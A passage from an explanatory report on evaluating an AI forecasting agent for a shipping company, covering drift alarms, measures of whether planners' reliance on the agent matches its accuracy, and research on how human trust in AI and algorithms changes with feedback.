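An alarm comes later than the change that caused it, but the last week at zero on a CUSUM chart gives a rough date for the change. In the example above, that was week 2, six weeks before the alarm, so the company should look for updates made around week 3.

PITMonitor estimates the date of the change separately, by finding the split after which the ranks are least evenly spread. In Farran's tests, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 outcomes for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. When the change happened in three stages, the average error was 1,839 outcomes, because the method usually picked the strongest stage instead of the first. If a company's search tool fails one source at a time, the estimated date could therefore be months later than the actual start of the trouble.

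The evidence against a forecasting model can fall while its forecasts are still faulty. In tests by Grob and colleagues, one model's forecasts of American inflation were too cautious in the 1990s, and the evidence against it rose to about 10⁴. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too confident, but the evidence fell because the test was still weighted towards detecting excessive caution. A conventional test on the full record found no problem (p = 0.97) because the two errors had largely cancelled out.

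Some alarms can narrow down the cause. Xu tests separately for a change in how many borrowers repay early and a change in which ones do. The second test takes the month's total as given and checks whether the borrowers who repaid early were those with the highest predicted chances. For the shipping company, if 20 of 60 closed ports reopened, the test would check whether they were the 20 that the agent rated most likely to reopen, so a general fall in reopenings couldn't set it off.

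Xu monitored a regularly retrained model and an unchanged one on mortgage data from January 2016 to August 2025. The alarm for errors in the total went off in January 2018 for both models, while the alarm for a serious weakening in the link between scores and repayments never did. A more sensitive alarm, for any change in that link, went off for the unchanged model in April 2018. If only the total is wrong, a company can shift all the forecasts up or down, but if the link has weakened, it has to start replacing parts of the model.

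## Measuring whether operators' trust matches reliability

If the alarms show that the agent has become worse at forecasting when strikes will end, the planner should give its strike forecasts less weight. The company needs a way to check whether the planner does this. The usual starting point is *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines.

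Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that people may not use a machine they trust if it takes too much effort. Neither trust nor reliance necessarily matches the machine's reliability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours as the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

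Lee and See judge how well trust matches reliability by the average level of trust, and also by how much trust changes when reliability changes, how quickly it changes, and whether it differs between the machine's functions. A planner who trusts the agent moderately on every question may have the right level of trust on average. But if the agent is excellent at forecasting storms and poor at forecasting strikes, the planner trusts it too little on storms and too much on strikes.

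### Asking operators what they think

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. If a planner's answers average 6 out of 7, that may be appropriate for an excellent agent but far too high for a poor one. The rating alone doesn't show whether the planner's trust is justified, and no formula converts it into a Brier score. If a company's trust ratings rise every quarter, its staff may be trusting the agent more than its accuracy justifies, and increasingly so.

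Questionnaires can also be insensitive to the performance people have just seen. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how good the predictions were. Which set people saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in a 30-item trust questionnaire filled in afterwards.

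Case-by-case ratings are therefore more informative, but people may not distinguish between the qualities they are asked to rate. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between these ratings were 0.87 to 0.93, so a company gains little by asking for all three.

The company learns more by asking for a number that it can compare with its log. For example, it could ask the planner, "Of the next 20 ports that the agent gives about an 80% chance of reopening in time, how many will?" If the planner answers 16 but only 60% of such ports have recently reopened in time, the planner expects four too many.

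People's estimates of an AI system's reliability tend to stay the same for a while and then jump. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw whether an AI system was right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. People left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 cases where they could have revised it. On average, estimates moved about half as far as a standard statistical calculation implied, but when people did revise an estimate, they moved it almost the full distance.

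A person whose estimate hasn't changed may still have learned something. Biswas and colleagues point out that the person may have changed their mind slightly and rounded the answer, or left the slider alone. Asking monthly is probably better than asking after every forecast, because small changes have time to add up. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show how the planner uses the forecasts.

### Counting agreements and mistakes

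The simplest measure of behaviour is how often the planner's decision agrees with the agent's forecast. But the planner and the agent both read the harbour master's notices, so they would often agree even if the planner never looked at the forecast. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI system agreed from the start.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI system in which the final decision follows the AI system. To use this measure, the company has to record the planner's initial decision before showing them the forecast.

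The log should also show whether the planner opened the forecast. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants in a university course made numerical forecasts, and in ten rounds they had to type a code to see an AI system's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code but in only 24.6% with a ten-character one. Twenty participants never obtained it. The rounds also differed in topic and order, so effort may not explain the whole drop. When the code had ten characters and an eight-second limit, 31 of 58 attempts failed, so a log of successful views alone would make some people who wanted the advice look uninterested.

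Many researchers also separate disagreements by who was right. Suppose the planner and the agent disagree about whether each of 100 ships should sail or divert, and the agent turns out to be right about 75 of them. The planner can't tell the good advice from the bad and follows 80% of each.

| | Planner follows the agent | Planner keeps own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 60 | 15 |
| Agent wrong | 20 | 5 |

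The planner accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects 20% of the wrong advice. These two rates are more informative than the 80% switching rate alone, because the planner could improve one while making the other worse.

However, the usual reading of these rates can lead to the wrong remedy. The planner makes 35 mistakes but would make only 25 by following the agent every time. Yet "over-reliance" looks like the main problem, because 20 of the 35 mistakes come from following wrong advice. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments, where researchers attributed most of the participants' mistakes to following the AI system too much, even though participants would have done better by always following it.

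The loss from relying on the agent too much or too little can be separated from the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a planner and the agent disagree 100 times, and one of them is right each time. Fifty disagreements concern storms, where the agent is right 45 times, and 50 concern strikes, where it is right 20 times. The best policy is to follow the agent on storms and ignore it on strikes, which gives 75 right decisions. A planner who follows it on a random half of each group also relies on it 50 times but gets only 50 decisions right on average, and the whole loss comes from not distinguishing storms from strikes.

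In one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. The original researchers had suggested that participants relied on the system too much. Participants did follow it somewhat too often, but again, following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. Lowering their general trust therefore wouldn't have helped much.

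### Weight of advice

These counts treat every forecast as a yes or a no. An operator can also move part of the way towards a forecast, and the standard measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the planner first gives the port a 40% chance of reopening, sees the agent's 70% and settles on 60%, the weight is 20/30, or 0.67. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the forecast and 1 if the planner adopts it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, notes that weights can also fall outside this range, for example when someone moves away from the advice.

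The measure becomes unstable when the two starting estimates are close. If the planner starts at 68%, sees a forecast of 70% and settles on 71%, the weight is 1.5, even though the planner's estimate has risen by only three percentage points.

The same average weight can also result from very different habits. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.3 as a common average and models it as a mixture of ignoring advice, adopting it and compromising. A planner with an average of 0.3 might move 30% of the way toward the forecast every time, or adopt three forecasts in ten and ignore the rest. The company should look at the individual weights as well as their average.

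The method of averaging matters too. Suppose the planner ignores a forecast 5 points from the initial estimate and fully adopts another 30 points away. The average of the two weights is 0.5. An alternative is to find the single weight that best fits all the revisions together:

pooled weight = sum of (final − initial) × (advice − initial) / sum of (advice − initial)²

This gives 0.97, because the larger disagreement counts for much more.

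In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a company's AI system ranked first among the advisers by pooled weight but last by average weight. The pooled weights were 0.65 for the company's system, 0.55 for a personal AI system and 0.55 for a human expert. The average weights in the same rounds were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44. The margins of error on the pooled weights overlap widely, so neither ranking is certain, but a company that changed methods halfway through the year could easily mistake the difference for a change in trust. The pooled weight suits the planner better because it emphasises the cases in which the agent could change a decision.

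All these calculations require the planner to give an estimate before seeing the agent's forecast, and asking for one may change the planner's behaviour. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The company could ask for initial estimates on a random sample of questions, then check whether the planner's decisions on those questions differ from decisions on the rest.

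The log should also record the final action separately from the final estimate. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction, and no fixed rule connected the two. Similarly, a planner may raise an estimate to 66% and still divert the ship.

### How much weight the agent deserves

A planner's weight of 0.67 may be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the planner and the agent are. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts in 1969. The simplest version assumes that neither forecaster's errors lean in one direction and that the two sets of errors are independent. If the agent's forecast gets weight *w*, the error variance of the combined forecast is

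(1 − *w*)² × operator's error variance + *w*² × system's error variance.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

best weight = operator's error variance / (operator's error variance + system's error variance).

Suppose the planner's estimates have an error variance of 0.04 around the true chances, and the agent's have 0.02. The best weight on the agent is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. If the agent's variance drifts to 0.06, the best weight falls to 0.04/0.10, or 0.40. A planner who stays at 0.67 now relies too much on the agent.

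The combined error variance is then 0.031, compared with 0.024 at the best weight. The planner alone would have 0.04, so even a planner who over-relies on the agent does better with it than without it. In general, using the wrong weight increases the combined variance by the squared distance from the best weight, multiplied by the sum of the planner's and agent's error variances, so small departures from the best weight add very little.

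Shared information breaks the simple formula. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, derives a version that allows for it:

best weight = (operator's variance − covariance) / (operator's variance + system's variance − 2 × covariance)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of errors move together. Suppose the planner relies on the same harbour notices as the agent, makes all the agent's errors and adds some independent ones. With the original variances of 0.04 for the planner and 0.02 for the agent, the covariance is 0.02 and the best weight on the agent's forecast is 1, because the planner's own estimate adds only noise. The planner who gave the agent a weight of 0.67 was therefore under-relying on it.

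Measuring errors against outcomes creates a similar problem, because both forecasters' errors include the same unavoidable part. If that part is 0.15, the planner's Brier score is 0.19 and the agent's is 0.17. With these scores, the simple formula gives a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.67. After the drift, it gives 0.48 instead of 0.40, so the weight falls by 0.05 instead of 0.27.

The company can avoid both problems by estimating the best weight directly from the log:

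best weight = sum of (outcome − initial) × (advice − initial) / sum of (advice − initial)²

This is the formula for the pooled weight of advice, with the outcome (coded 0 or 1) replacing the planner's final estimate. It gives the fixed weight that would have produced the lowest Brier score on those questions. The weight needs no separate adjustment for shared information or unavoidable error, but the company should first correct any consistent bias in either set of forecasts.

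The estimated best weight is noisy. If the planner gives an initial estimate for 40 independent questions a week, the weight's standard error in this example is 0.10 to 0.13 with one month of questions, so a fall from 0.67 to 0.40 could be chance. With three months, the standard error is 0.06 to 0.07, and the fall would be clear. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also notes that estimated "optimal" weights often do worse in practice than a simple average. One quarter's results are not enough reason for the company to tell a planner to move from 0.50 to 0.58.

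### Plotting the gap

The company can now plot the planner's actual weight minus the best weight, with months along the horizontal axis and a separate line for each type of question. Points above zero indicate over-reliance, and those below indicate under-reliance. In the invented example below, each figure uses the three months up to that date.

| | Storms: best | Storms: actual | Storms: gap | Strikes: best | Strikes: actual | Strikes: gap |
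|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
| July | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.67 | +0.15 |
| August | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.66 | +0.26 |

The planner gives the agent's forecasts about the same weight every month and on both types of question, although the agent is getting worse at forecasting strikes. A single line averaging the two types would show a gap of only 0.11 in August. The company should also plot the weights themselves, because the same gap could open if the planner started trusting the agent more while its accuracy stayed the same.

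The company knows the actual weight on the day of the forecast, but it can't calculate the best weight until it knows the outcomes. For 30-day questions, it can't complete the August row until the end of September. The planner didn't have those outcomes in August either, so the gap between the two weights is evidence of a mismatch but not necessarily of carelessness. To judge the planner fairly, the company can also calculate the best weight using only the outcomes known when the planner made each decision.

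### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If a port really had a 70% chance of reopening but stayed shut, an evaluator who calls the advice "wrong" and the planner who followed it "over-reliant" is treating bad luck as a mistake.

The label also depends on the operator's costs. If the forecast gives a 70% chance that the port will reopen, the shipping company's planner should let the ship sail, but the company that can divert a ship for $75,000 should divert. If the port then stays shut, the same forecast will have led the first company to the wrong action and the second to the right one.

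A poor override can look wise in hindsight. Suppose the planner ignores a sound forecast of a 70% chance that the port will reopen and diverts the ship, and the port stays shut. The diversion saved $300,000, but it cost $200,000, while the expected cost of sailing was $150,000. A planner who made the same choice every time would lose an average of $50,000 per ship compared with following the forecast.

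Some proposed measures have this hindsight built in. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses reliance as a stand-in for trust and defines poor trust calibration as the reward a team loses compared with the choices that turn out best. Suppose the planner sends ships to ten ports that each have a 70% chance of reopening, and three stay shut. Diverting those three ships would have saved $900,000, so the measure shows a large failure of trust, although nobody could have known which three to divert. The measure correctly ranks this policy above diverting all ten ships, which would lose $1.4 million. But the measured loss would also rise in a month when ports were harder to predict, even if the planner's trust was perfectly calibrated.

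The company can judge overrides fairly by looking at many of them together. It could collect all the ports that the agent gave about a 70% chance of reopening but the planner treated as too risky. If only 45% of them reopened, the planner probably had information that the agent lacked. If 70% reopened, the overrides wasted money. The company can make this comparison because whether a port reopens doesn't depend on where the ship goes.

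In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object more broadly that trust calibration assumes that somebody can determine whether the AI system was right, that its reliability is stable enough to serve as a reference, and that the options are fixed. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path and slips in a storm because the path has no shelter. Assessing whether the hiker trusted the advice too much would not reveal that the shortest path was the wrong thing to look for.

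The planner's problem fits these assumptions better than most, because the question has a resolution rule and the company knows its costs. But if the ship could also slow down and wait for news, a planner might trust an accurate forecast the right amount and still overlook the best option.

### CRiDiT, a test with trust and reliability on one scale

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a system that scores a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1, while the person works. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, in one session each, for a total of 144 logged steps. The system calculated the trust score mainly from whether the person accepted the chatbot's answers, and to a lesser extent from their ratings. A hidden observer changed some of the answers and recorded how each change should affect the chatbot's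 trustworthiness. The system displayed a warning when the two scores differed by more than a set amount.

People's trust hardly changed when the chatbot got worse. In 16 of 25 such cases, the trust score stayed the same at the next step, even though the screen displayed the chatbot's score. Warnings also seemed to have little effect. When CRiDiT classed someone as over-trusting and displayed only a warning, the trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

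These unchanged scores are hard to interpret. Some people may have missed the flaws or thought them unimportant, and, as in the study by Biswas and colleagues, an unchanged report may hide a small change of mind. The chatbot's score was also the observer's judgement rather than a measurement of its answers. The study had 15 people and did not assign warnings at random, so it is better evidence about the measuring system than about people in general.

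Ding and colleagues themselves criticize reducing trust and reliability to one number each. They had set the chatbot's initial score at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge test, while people's initial trust scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. CRiDiT therefore classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. The general test score was a poor guide to the chatbot's performance on a particular legal task, and there was no evidence that 0.7 on one scale meant the same as 0.7 on the other.

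The size of the gap was misleading too. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, where they wanted CRiDiT to react most readily. But the gaps in those sessions were smaller, so it reacted at 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial ones. A gap also doesn't show which of the two scores caused it. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should compare the evidence behind the scores instead of only subtracting one from the other.

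Plotting the actual and best weights avoids the problem of scale, because both describe how far to move towards the same forecasts and the best weight comes from outcomes. But the gap between them is still only a number, so if it widens for strikes, the company should be able to pull up the forecasts behind that point and see which ones the planner followed, what evidence the agent had found and what the planner knew at the time.

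## How operators' reliance changes with experience and feedback

The invented planner in the example above kept giving the agent's strike forecasts about two thirds of the weight while the best weight fell to 0.40. Real people can be just as slow to react when nobody tells them how earlier advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments.

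Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

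In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, about a question they were unsure of, they followed the helpful assistant 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the correct answers, and the three assistants persuaded similar shares of them (90%, 88% and 89%).

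In the third experiment, which had 420 students, each student's fifth question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was always a mistake. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and gave some a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
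|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's record clearly affected how many people it persuaded. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.35). The students behind the 67% figure had correctly learned that their assistant was reliable, and this made them easier to mislead when it gave bad advice. An operator whose agent has a long good record is in the same position in the weeks after the agent gets worse.

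Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for hints. De Neufville wants agents to give explanations, which can help a planner, but a fluent explanation may also make a wrong forecast more convincing.

Students without feedback could partly recognize bad advice. During the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it wasn't. Yet those who had heard four false arguments were no warier in the fifth conversation. A planner could similarly override several strike forecasts, each for a good reason, without concluding that the agent has become bad at forecasting strikes.

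These experiments are better evidence that people need to see outcomes than of how far a professional would follow a bad agent. Each participant had five short conversations in one session, and the students earned nothing for being right. The assistant was also told to persuade, whereas a forecasting agent reports its findings. A planner with $500,000 at stake and years of experience may be more careful, although students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

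The laboratory task was easier than the planner's job in one respect, because the students with feedback learned immediately whether an answer was right. The planner may learn only weeks later that a port stayed shut after a forecast of an 80% chance that it would reopen. Even if such forecasts are well calibrated, that should happen one time in five.

### Estimates that don't move, and habits that don't follow

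The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues showed that even immediate feedback often leaves people's estimates of an AI system unchanged. The researchers distinguish three failures that an average would combine. A person's estimate of the system may not change, it may change in the right direction but by too little, or it may change while the person keeps using the system as before.

Participants were more likely to change their estimates when an outcome sharply contradicted them. Some never changed theirs in 30 decisions, and by the end of a task their estimates were off by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.211 for everyone else, although both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust machines predicted who would never change their estimates, so a company probably can't identify such planners in advance.

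The third failure may explain a result in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Students followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time in the last conversation, then rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, well below the others. They may have trusted it a little more when they made the choice, but they had already seen it argue for the wrong answer all four times, so more error statistics might not have helped. A planner who distrusts the agent but still follows it needs a rule for when to disregard it, such as ignoring its strike forecasts unless a second source agrees.

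How far should one outcome move an estimate? Biswas and colleagues use this formula as their standard:

new estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) / (*S* + number of new outcomes)

Here *S* is the weight of the old estimate, measured in past outcomes. Suppose the planner believes that ports rated at 80% reopen 80% of the time, and gives this belief the weight of 20 outcomes. The estimate should fall to 16/21 (76%) if the next such port stays shut and rise to 17/21 (81%) if it reopens.

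The formula treats the system's reliability as constant, so it works poorly for an agent that may be drifting. If the planner's belief carries as much weight as 100 outcomes and only six of the next ten ports reopen, the new estimate is still 78%, even if the true rate has dropped to 60%. A planner who follows the formula exactly can therefore notice a decline far too late. Recent outcomes should get extra weight when there is reason to think something has changed.

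### What happens over months

Few studies follow people long enough to show how their reliance on AI changes. *Missing Pieces* (2024) calls its trial of an AI scheduling tool for gig drivers longitudinal, but the trial covered only seven days of use within two weeks. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews the research on repeated use and describes the long-term evidence as insufficient. It cites Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

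Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at one German campus three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 11 of 21 people in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the third. Some participants dropped out and others joined between waves (the second had 36 people), so part of the rise may reflect who answered. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, the share who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. The two shares may cover different people, since only those who had used ChatGPT were asked what they believed.

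The survey had no control group and no statistical tests. More importantly for an operator, it measured how much people used AI but not how reliable the AI was at each point. ChatGPT may have improved over those months, in which case heavier use could have been sensible.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) interviewed logistics experts with years of experience about an AI planning system, which some of them had used since its introduction. They had come to trust the system although they could list its faults. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system weakened that trust, because they left the experts feeling less in control and less able to understand it. To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode some decisions they knew were correct, which would look like distrust in a log.

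The best evidence that professionals notice a change in accuracy comes from retail. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners changed the forecasts less as the system improved. They also lowered forecasts that tended to be too high and raised those that tended to be too low.

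Planners see sales figures quickly and for thousands of products, so their conditions are close to ideal for learning from experience. A shipping planner who sees a few strikes a month has much less to learn from.

### Giving up on an algorithm, and correcting it too much

People can also react too strongly to an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This was because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

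The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly fits this. Adults recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. Across all conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. When advisers were wrong half the time, GPT-5's success rate in disagreements fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisers' rate fell from 50% to 45%.

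Reliance on the AI fell more after mistakes than reliance on the humans did, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but it started so high that it still ended no lower. When a company introduces a forecasting agent today, its planners may not begin as sceptics.

McKinley and colleagues likewise found, in the laboratory and at the retailer, that people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than to those from a traditional model. The retailer's planners also made larger changes to the AI's forecasts overall. This second result is harder to interpret because the AI system was newer, and planners may distrust any replacement at first.

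In demand forecasting, software estimates how much of a product will sell, and planners can change the estimate. Researchers have long asked whether these changes help. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

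*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) found the same pattern in about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. Planners showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

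Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts at a European retailer in 2019 and found that planners' changes to them did not improve accuracy on average. Large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally better.

The shipping planner is probably more tempted to make overrides that keep ships on course than ones that divert them, since a diversion costs money immediately. The company should therefore check the two kinds separately. If the first kind usually turns out badly and the second well, a single success rate for all overrides would hide the difference.

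Overrides should be judged on profit as well as accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, in which profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts fed into an inventory system. The merchants may have been better judges than the planners in the other studies. Running out of a part can also cost more than keeping an extra one in stock, so an override that makes the forecast less accurate can still raise profits.

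### Few, late and memorable outcomes

The planner can learn little about drift from experience alone. Suppose the planner handles five port strikes a month, the agent gives each port about an 80% chance of reopening within 30 days, and the true rate falls to 60% in June. The planner can't know all of June's outcomes until the end of July. Even then, there is a 34% chance that at most one of the five ports stayed shut, which is no worse than the average of one expected if the agent's forecasts were still accurate. If the true rate had stayed at 80%, there would still be a 26% chance that two or more ports stayed shut.

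The order in which outcomes arrive makes this worse. Only reopenings can resolve before the deadline, so every outcome the planner sees in the first weeks after the decline seems to confirm the agent's forecasts. The planner learns of failures to reopen later, all at once, when the deadline passes.

Some outcomes also make a stronger impression than others. Everyone in the company hears about a stranded ship, but an unnecessary diversion may go unmentioned. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that people's willingness to rely on an AI system depended on how serious its mistakes were and when they happened.

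After a bad outcome, people may blame the wrong cause. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The players divided five aircraft between the two tasks over seven minutes and saw the final result at the end of each game. They changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the failure and tended to blame one of the advisers.

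The study was small, and the players had only minutes to forget what they had done, whereas the planner has a month. In that time the agent may get a new model, and the planner will make dozens of other decisions. After one ship gets stuck in a strike, the planner could easily stop trusting the agent's storm forecasts, which are still good, and then trust its strike forecasts again once the memory fades.

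### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A regular scorecard is the obvious remedy, because it lets planners check the log instead of relying on memory. The experiments by Jones and colleagues strongly support showing people outcomes, but they don't test a monthly report on probability forecasts. *The confidence equation*, a summary from the Journal of Management Studies by researchers who studied how people take AI advice, recommends a dashboard that shows an employee's predictions beside the AI's and the actual results. Biswas and colleagues suggest cumulative summaries for people whose estimates don't change, as an idea that still needs testing.

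A scorecard for the planner might read, "Of 40 strike-bound ports rated at about 80% last quarter, 24 reopened in time. The quarter before, 33 did." Counts like these are easier to act on than a Brier score. The recent quarter needs its own line because older results would otherwise mask a recent change, just as they slow the updating formula. The scorecard should include only groups of forecasts whose deadlines have all passed, because successes can be recorded before the deadline but failures can't, which makes early results look too good.

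There is more direct evidence for reporting separate error rates for each type of question. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) describes two experiments in which supervisors chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. Supervisors who saw only the overall success rate of revisions were too optimistic about them and stuck too closely to the average. In the second experiment, supervisors saw separate rates by the direction and size of the revision. They used the more detailed guidance more, but only when the rates were far apart.

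The planner would therefore probably benefit from knowing that the agent's 80% forecasts come true 82% of the time after storms but 60% of the time during strikes. Separate rates for strikes by dockers (61%) and by tugboat crews (58%) would add clutter and be based on too few cases.

Nobody seems to have tested notices of version changes directly, and the interviews with logistics experts give reasons for and against them. If unexplained changes in the system's behaviour undermined the experts' sense of control, a notice should help. But the experts were also unsettled by how often people tried to improve the system, and frequent notices would remind them of it. "We have upgraded to a new model" gives the planner nothing to act on and may raise expectations that the next mistake will disappoint. It would be more useful to tell the planner that the new version did better than the old one on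 storms, and that there are too few results on strikes to compare the two.

Asking planners for their own estimate before showing them the forecast protects less against bad forecasts than it might seem to, though the practice is popular and the company needs those estimates to calculate the weight of advice. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, every participant answered first and stated a confidence level, but an assistant with a record of four wrong answers still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. Among participants who were initially correct, those who were more confident were harder to persuade. Their predicted chance of being persuaded by a language model fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence.

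The same habit can also make people ignore good advice. According to the summary in the *Journal of Management Studies*, people who received AI advice, including full-time employees, stayed too close to their own first estimates. Earlier research that Ventura and colleagues cite found that people relied less on bad advice when they committed to an answer first. Attachment to a first answer could explain both effects. If so, it would help the planner with strikes but hurt with storms.

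Another option is to let operators make limited changes to the forecast. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. However, the retail studies suggest that many of these changes will make the forecasts less accurate. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that statistically correcting planners' adjusted forecasts for their usual biases improved the results.

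Collecting what the planner knows before the system makes its forecast may work better than having the planner adjust the forecast afterward. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) reports research by Brau and colleagues in which building planners' judgment into the model beat later adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, would limit human intervention to special events that the system doesn't know about, such as a supplier's strike.

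Some companies are starting to hand the adjustment to an AI agent. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the travel company Trip.com that revises a statistical forecast of airline ticket sales. It can't overwrite the original forecast, it has to record the evidence for each revision, and it later compares both versions with actual sales. On a domestic route around the Spring Festival of 2026, its revisions cut the average daily error from 530 to 119. This result covers only one holiday and one route, chosen by the people who built the system.

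The same record-keeping would work for human overrides. If the planner hears from a union official that talks have resumed, they can enter that fact and have the agent forecast again. The log then holds the forecasts with and without the tip, along with the planner's own estimate. After a few dozen such cases, the company can see whether the tips improve the forecasts.

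## Running the evaluation for a year: intervals, graders and rules for updates

The shipping company now has a log, scores, alarms and a way to measure its planners' trust. It still has to decide how often to run the expensive checks, who should grade the agent's work and when to accept a new version of the agent. Some of the best evidence on running an evaluation for months comes from an agent that interviews job applicants.

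### A stricter grader can hide an improvement

The recruiting firm micro1 uses an AI agent called Zara to hold tens of thousands of live video interviews a week. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed the scores that human reviewers gave 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. The reviewers worked in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, and rated nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, sound quality and the structure of the conversation.

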